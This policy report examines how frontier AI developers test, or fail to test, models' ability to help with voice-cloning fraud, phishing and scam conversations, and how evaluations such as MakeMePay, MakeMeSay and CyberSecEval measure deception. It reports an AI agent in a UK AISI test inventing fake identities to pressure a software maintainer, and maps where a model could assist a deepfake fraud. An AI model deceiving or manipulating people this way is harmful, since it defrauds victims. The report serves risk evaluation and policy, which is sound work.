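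In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to mark artificial audio, images and video in a form that software can detect, and generally requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties apply to small, narrow systems as well as general ones. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) presents them as part of the response to deepfakes. The Act set their start date as 2 August 2026, although the Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on sale more time to add the marks. The duties should help platforms recognise fake advertisements, but criminals making scam calls will not disclose that a voice is artificial.

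In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed giving people a right over realistic imitations of their face, body and voice, planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. People could demand that a website remove such an imitation. This would help against a fake celebrity endorsement that stays online, but not against an imitation used in a private call, because there would be nothing to remove.

Payment rules can protect fraud victims without anyone having to identify the tool used. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim, whether or not the caller used a cloned voice. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. The rules don't cover large companies such as Arup. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on narrower rules, which make banks liable when a fraudster poses as the customer's own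 bank. American law mainly protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, so a parent who chooses to pay a false kidnapper usually has a weaker claim.

Companies can also protect themselves by changing their procedures. The World Economic Forum recommends agreeing on safe words and calling people back on numbers verified in advance. Calling back would probably have exposed the Arup fraud before the first transfer, however convincing the recording was.

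### What a frontier model adds to a cloned voice

If criminals can download a convincing voice-cloning tool for free, a fraud threshold for frontier models will not stop them from using it. This is a good reason not to expect frontier frameworks to prevent impersonation, but a weaker reason to leave fraud out of them, because the voice is only one part of the crime. The steps in the Arup fraud show where a general model could help criminals, although nothing in the official account suggests that these criminals used one.

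| Step | What it required | Possible help from a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to imitate and whom to contact | Research on the company and its staff | Finding and summarising public information |
| The first email | A plausible story | Writing it, which older models can also do |
| The video conference | Copied faces and voices | A script; specialised tools can make the recording |
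| Messages after the meeting | Consistent instructions and answers to questions | Carrying on the conversation |
| Receiving the money | Five bank accounts | Record-keeping, and perhaps opening accounts |

Jackson and colleagues report that criminals already use AI throughout the fraud supply chain. Voice conversion still requires a person to talk to each victim, and a general model could add most by replacing that person. A language model connected to a cloned voice could hold many conversations at once. In the small trial of automated scam calls, a model was able to carry out the steps when the victim cooperated. Criminals could also use this combination to call help desks, where they would seek access instead of money.

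Criminals may not need a frontier model to talk to victims in a cloned voice. A fake call about a car accident lasts a few minutes and follows a predictable script, and a small model may be better suited to it because it answers faster. A capable model would help more with a long investment scam or a call to a finance director who asks detailed questions. A developer could test how much its newest model adds by comparing it with a free model that uses the same cloned voice. If the two performed about equally, restricting the new model would do little to prevent fraud.

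Some impersonation doesn't depend on AI. The largest phone scam that Hong Kong police recorded in the first half of 2026 cost a company HK$14.5 million. According to The Standard's *Police arrest 61 in citywide crackdown as phone scams surge* (2026), the callers posed as an overseas chief executive by changing the number that appeared on an employee's phone. The fraud came to light when the bank asked the parent company about the transfer.

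## What is tested and what goes untracked

If a frontier model contributes to fraud mainly by conversing with victims, its developer could measure that ability before release. Whether the developer does so depends a good deal on which hazard category it puts fraud in. Most tests in the cyber category measure what a model can do to machines.

### Six things to test and five that count

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 guide divides cyber evaluations into six domains and separately lists five abilities as strong signs that a model may have reached a threshold. The table pairs each domain with the closest ability, though the Forum doesn't pair them itself.

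| What developers test | Closest sign of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Planning an attack, including collecting information on particular targets |
| Social engineering | None |
| Malicious code generation | Developing complex malware |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation | Discovering a new zero-day exploit |
| Use of hacking tools | None of its own |
| Network operations | Gaining higher privileges inside a system |
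| All six, in principle | Attacking a hardened target autonomously |

Tool use has no separate test either, but this hardly matters. A model can't attack a hardened target by itself without using tools, so a test of autonomous attacks covers both. That test should also cover deception, since the easiest way into a well-protected company may be to deceive its help desk, but it can do so only if it includes someone to deceive.

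The Forum doesn't explain the omission. Its five abilities relate to two thresholds that most members share in some form: a model lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out whole attacks by itself. For each ability, developers are supposed to check whether the model performs significantly better than other available resources, a standard that does not rule out deception.

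The Forum names nine public benchmarks that its members cite, and most of them test either security knowledge or the ability to work on software. Only one, Meta's CyberSecEval, comes from a series known to include a phishing simulation.

### Why hacking tests have nobody to deceive

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) describes a typical round of capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text. OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and more than 100 public challenges, including exploiting web applications, taking programs apart and breaking encryption. It ran each challenge 16 times. Given twelve attempts at each, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school challenges, 16% of the university challenges and 2% of the professional challenges.

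This works because a program can restore the machine after every run and check whether the model has found the text, so more than 1,600 runs need almost no human labour. By contrast, a help-desk worker used as a test target would learn from the first call, get tired and expect payment. They would also have to agree to take part, and people who know someone may try to deceive them are probably harder to deceive.

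A cyber range is a larger exercise on a simulated network. The Forum points out that ranges may be unrealistic because they have no defenders. They also usually have no employees who could open an attachment or answer the phone.

Testing only technical intrusion can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network by technical means in 2% of attempts. Suppose it could also talk a help desk into resetting a password in 30% of calls and, once it had a login, finish the intrusion 20% of the time. It would then succeed through the help desk in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of attempts, but the developer would measure only the 2%.

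### Phishing in Google DeepMind's attack chains

Google DeepMind has tried to tie its cyber tests to whole attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) started with over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some involved deception, such as generating fake company profiles or making business email compromise messages more persuasive. The researchers then chose seven typical kinds of attack, listing phishing first.

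For each kind of attack, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the steps that take attackers the most effort. They name three for phishing: gathering information about the target, creating something malicious to send, and delivering it. They don't include getting the target to believe the message, although they expect AI to write more convincing emails.

The tests cover even less of phishing than the analysis does. DeepMind took 50 tasks from the security company Pattern Labs, all of them capture-the-flag challenges, and listed the techniques they represent at each stage of an attack. The list for the delivery stage, when a phishing message would arrive, includes cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and intercepting traffic, but not phishing. DeepMind also recommends test environments with simulated user behaviour, which is closer to what a phishing test would need.

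Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 11 of the 50 tasks. The result closest to phishing is its 11% success rate at gathering information. That category includes both searching public sources and scanning networks, so the rate doesn't measure how well the model could research a phishing target such as a finance clerk.

DeepMind's survey of experts could be used to defend this choice. Ten offensive security specialists at Google estimated the resources needed to repeat each stage of thirteen major attacks. On average, preparing the malicious code took about 36% of the resources and reconnaissance 19%, while delivery took only 8%. At least two of the attacks, on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and Ireland's health service in 2021, began with phishing emails. If delivery already takes so few resources even in attacks this serious, AI can't save attackers much by making it easier.

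However, the experts estimated the effort for a median-skilled specialist at Google, who presumably writes good English and knows how large companies work. A criminal without those advantages could find the same email much harder to write. The survey also did not measure how likely the message was to work. An attacker who spends only a day on a call may still get no second chance if it fails.

### Models that play the victim

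Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) treats automated social engineering as a cyber risk alongside three kinds of hacking. Its test uses a language model in place of a human victim. One model invents a victim with a job, interests and a cultural background, and another plays that person in a conversation. The model under test tries to get the victim to install malware or reveal company secrets, and a judge model grades the attempt.

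The researchers ran 250 cases for each model. Four people also graded ten cases per model from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which of the five models had written them. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B averaged 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B averaged 1.53. The human grades correlated closely with the judge model's (0.89).

That correlation shows that people and the judge model rated the attacker's persuasiveness similarly, but not that a real employee would have done what the simulated one did. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that simulated victims may not behave like people.

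Meta's main paper on these models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that the judge model rated 24% of Llama 3 70B's phishing attempts as successful, but only 14% of those by the much larger Llama 3 405B. If each figure comes from 250 cases, that is 60 successes against 35, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The smaller model may have been better at phishing, or it may have scored higher because Llama 3 70B also played both the victim and the judge, and its outputs in those roles may have favored messages in its own style.

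OpenAI built a similar test, MakeMePay, and classified it under persuasion. One model plays a con artist and another, GPT-4o, plays a "mark" who has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations with each con-artist model and measured how often the model received a payment and how much of the total $100,000 it took.

Different models did better on the two measures. GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model, partly by asking for as little as $2 or $3. If every payment had been $3, it would have taken $1,710 in total. OpenAI's deep research model, without web browsing, took 21% of the money, or about $21,000. GPT-4.5's approach would suit a fake charity with millions of addresses to contact, while the deep research model would be more useful to an investment scammer.

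OpenAI labelled MakeMePay a test of manipulation and tested social engineering with a game called MakeMeSay. In this game, one model tries to get another to say a secret word, such as "crate", without the second model working out what the word is. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games against GPT-4o. The deep research model, which took the most money in MakeMePay, won only 24%. Neither result is an obvious guide to how the models would do against a help-desk agent.

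The victim in MakeMePay loses nothing by giving imaginary money away, and its behaviour depends heavily on its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Make Me Pay*, a version for its public collection of tests, offers three sets of instructions. The default victim is cautious without being very suspicious. The "guarded" victim knows that the other person will try to deceive it and must never give money away, while the "generous" victim wants to give the money away as soon as possible. The same model could probably look harmless against the guarded victim and dangerous against the generous one. Without a comparison with people, a developer can't say which victim is the most realistic.

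Another substitute is to grade the message itself, with no victim involved. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* grades AI-written emails on eight features, collected from 19 papers, that earlier research had linked to successful phishing, such as personalisation, natural language and emotional manipulation. Grading text is quick, but a feature that sounds manipulative may not work. In Google DeepMind's experiments with people, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief.

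Simulated victims are therefore most useful for comparing models under identical conditions. To decide whether any of those models is dangerous, a developer would first have to test several of them on human volunteers too and check whether both tests rank the models in the same order.

### What happened to MakeMePay

OpenAI used MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, two games played between models, as evidence when it rated GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion. The earlier *o3-mini System Card* also mentions two human evaluations of persuasion, but the GPT-4.5 card lists only the two games. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering its approach, because real-world persuasion also depends on personalisation, distribution at scale and repeated contact over time.

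OpenAI dropped the persuasion category two months later. According to their system card, o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, were the first models OpenAI released under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The framework no longer had a persuasion rating for the games to inform, so it gave OpenAI no reason to keep running them.

The UK AI Security Institute includes both MakeMeSay and Make Me Pay in its collection of tests, where anyone can run them on any model. The collection's maintainers gave Make Me Pay a new version number in February 2026. But few people seem to publish results. By April 2026, TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* page, which tracks MakeMeSay scores, had gone 13 months without an update. Its headline score was 60%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although OpenAI had reported 72% for GPT-4.5, so the page may well lack later results too.

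### Where developers publish their results

Developers have published their results under several different headings. The table gives examples from four companies and isn't a full record of what any of them has tested.

| Model | Test | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Simulated spear phishing | Cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (2025) | MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | Persuasion |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (2025) | Software tasks "related to fraud and resource acquisition" | Model autonomy |
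| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 50 hacking challenges, with no phishing | Cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) | Hacking challenges and cyber ranges, according to the Forum | Cybersecurity |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Persuading people to put money into invented funds | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta, Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | Simulated scam conversations | Cybersecurity |

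OpenAI mentions fraud under model autonomy, but the tasks in that category were meant to show whether a model could gather resources for itself. OpenAI's example is setting up another AI model on a server. GPT-4.5's score of 40% on these tasks has little to do with whether it could deceive anyone.

Meta has the most consistent approach, since it put deception under cybersecurity in both 2024 and 2026, but its two tests use different scenarios and scores. Results from different companies are even harder to compare. GPT-4.5's 57% in MakeMePay counts payments, while Muse Spark's 57.3 out of 100 in its scam conversations combines three grades for the quality of the attacker's messages.

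### Four cases and who would have caught them

Three of the four cases below have already appeared in other forms: a help-desk call that leads to ransomware (as at MGM), a deepfaked executive who orders a transfer (as at Arup), and a romance scam run by a chatbot. The fourth comes from a mid-2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program that others rely on.

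Attackers had used this method before. In 2022, accounts that were probably fake complained to the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems, that he was too slow and should accept help. He gave more control to a contributor who had won his trust by sending in useful changes for some months, so the attackers did not need a password or payment from him. In 2024 this contributor added a backdoor to the software, and a Microsoft engineer noticed it by chance before most systems had installed the altered version.

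| Case | Who tests for it | Does a threshold apply? | Who must report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk call leading to ransomware | Cyber teams test the intrusion, but rarely the call | Yes, to a severe enough intrusion | Often the victim company; the developer only in extreme cases |
| Deepfaked executive ordering a transfer | UK AISI, in text only; Meta, in part | Only Meta's Cyber 3, and only at a very large scale | In many countries, a bank that suspects a crime |
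| Automated romance scam | Meta and UK AISI | Meta's Cyber 3; perhaps Google DeepMind's manipulation level | In many countries, a bank that suspects a crime |
| Fake identities used on a maintainer | UK AISI | Not to the pressure itself; possibly to an attack that follows | Nobody clearly, since it happened in a test |

Victims and banks have most of the reporting duties. Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which would usually cover a ransomware attack as costly as MGM's. The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's information systems. Fraud by a fake executive on an ordinary video call may not meet that definition, even if the company loses more money than MGM did.

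American banks have to report suspicious transfers to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. In November 2024 the unit asked them to label reports when they suspected a deepfake. These labels could eventually produce better figures on AI-enabled fraud than victims' complaints do. But the reports are confidential, so an AI developer wouldn't learn from them that criminals had used its model.

Developers have to report much less. California's SB 53 requires them to tell the state about harm from a catastrophic risk, but MGM's losses of about $100 million were a tenth of the law's $1 billion threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, serious harm to property can count as a serious incident, so a developer might have to report a very large scam. It would first have to find out about the scam and accept that its model had contributed.

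The maintainer case fits these rules worst. California also requires reports of a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring it out. That part of the law doesn't cover a model that deceives a stranger. If such an agent invented identities without being told to, its developer might treat the behaviour as a control problem instead of cyber offense. OpenAI's list of research categories mentions social engineering by autonomous models, but without a threshold.

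A developer also couldn't rule out the behaviour just because its own tests had never produced it. In a 9 September note on its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Three ways to lose track of a risk

A risk can fall outside every category. Fraud that uses a deepfake of an executive, for example, fits neither cyber offense nor manipulation well. Unless a company interprets its categories broadly, nobody there is responsible for finding out whether a new model makes this fraud easier. Meta's Cyber 3 narrows the gap by including impersonation, but only as part of very large-scale scams.

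A risk can also be listed without a suitable test. The Forum lists social engineering and DeepMind lists phishing, but hacking challenges measure neither. Meta tests deceptive conversations, but only in writing, so the Clorox caller's main skill, sounding like a locked-out employee on the phone, remains untested. A missing test is harder for outsiders to notice than a missing category because the published list of risks looks complete.

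A test result may also have no effect on how a model is released. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the release of models rated medium for persuasion, so GPT-4.5 could set a record on MakeMePay without triggering new restrictions. Meta's scam test could in principle lead to safeguards, but Meta hasn't said what score would require them. The UK AI Security Institute can publish a worrying result, but it can't make a developer delay a release.

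A test is still worth running even if its results have no consequences, because other people can use the scores. If OpenAI had kept publishing MakeMePay results for every major model, outsiders would at least have known whether newer models were better at taking money from the same victim.

### Possible remedies

One proposal is to list social engineering under two categories, so that both the cyber and the manipulation teams have to consider it. This would help with cases such as the help-desk call, where one test could inform both ratings. The cyber team could put the call at the start of its simulated intrusion and give the model a login only if it persuaded a volunteer to reset the password. But each team may assume the other has done the work. Listing it twice also doesn't help if neither category has a threshold that the result could cross.

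Another proposal is to make one person responsible for the risk, whatever its category. Meta already makes its Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out risk assessments and publishing the reports on them, but its report on Muse Spark 1.1 didn't consider what the model's better hacking results meant for scams. Someone responsible for fraud in particular might have noticed the connection. That person still couldn't do much without a test that resembles the crime and a score, chosen beforehand, at which the company has to act.

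Meta promises a new report when it adds abilities such as speech to a released model, if they materially increase what the model can do in an area its framework covers. This could reveal that a model has become better at phone scams, but only if Meta compares the model's calls with its text conversations. The volunteers for that comparison could be trained help-desk staff who know, as real staff should, that some of their callers will be impostors.

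The easiest remedy may be to map each identified threat to the tests that measure it, which the Forum already suggests developers consider for other reasons. A developer could publish this map as a table, with a third column for the test result that would trigger safeguards. Blanks in the table would show which threats have no test and which tests have no result that would trigger safeguards. The table would still omit any risk the developer had never identified, so someone outside the company, such as a bank's fraud team, would need to check the list of threats.
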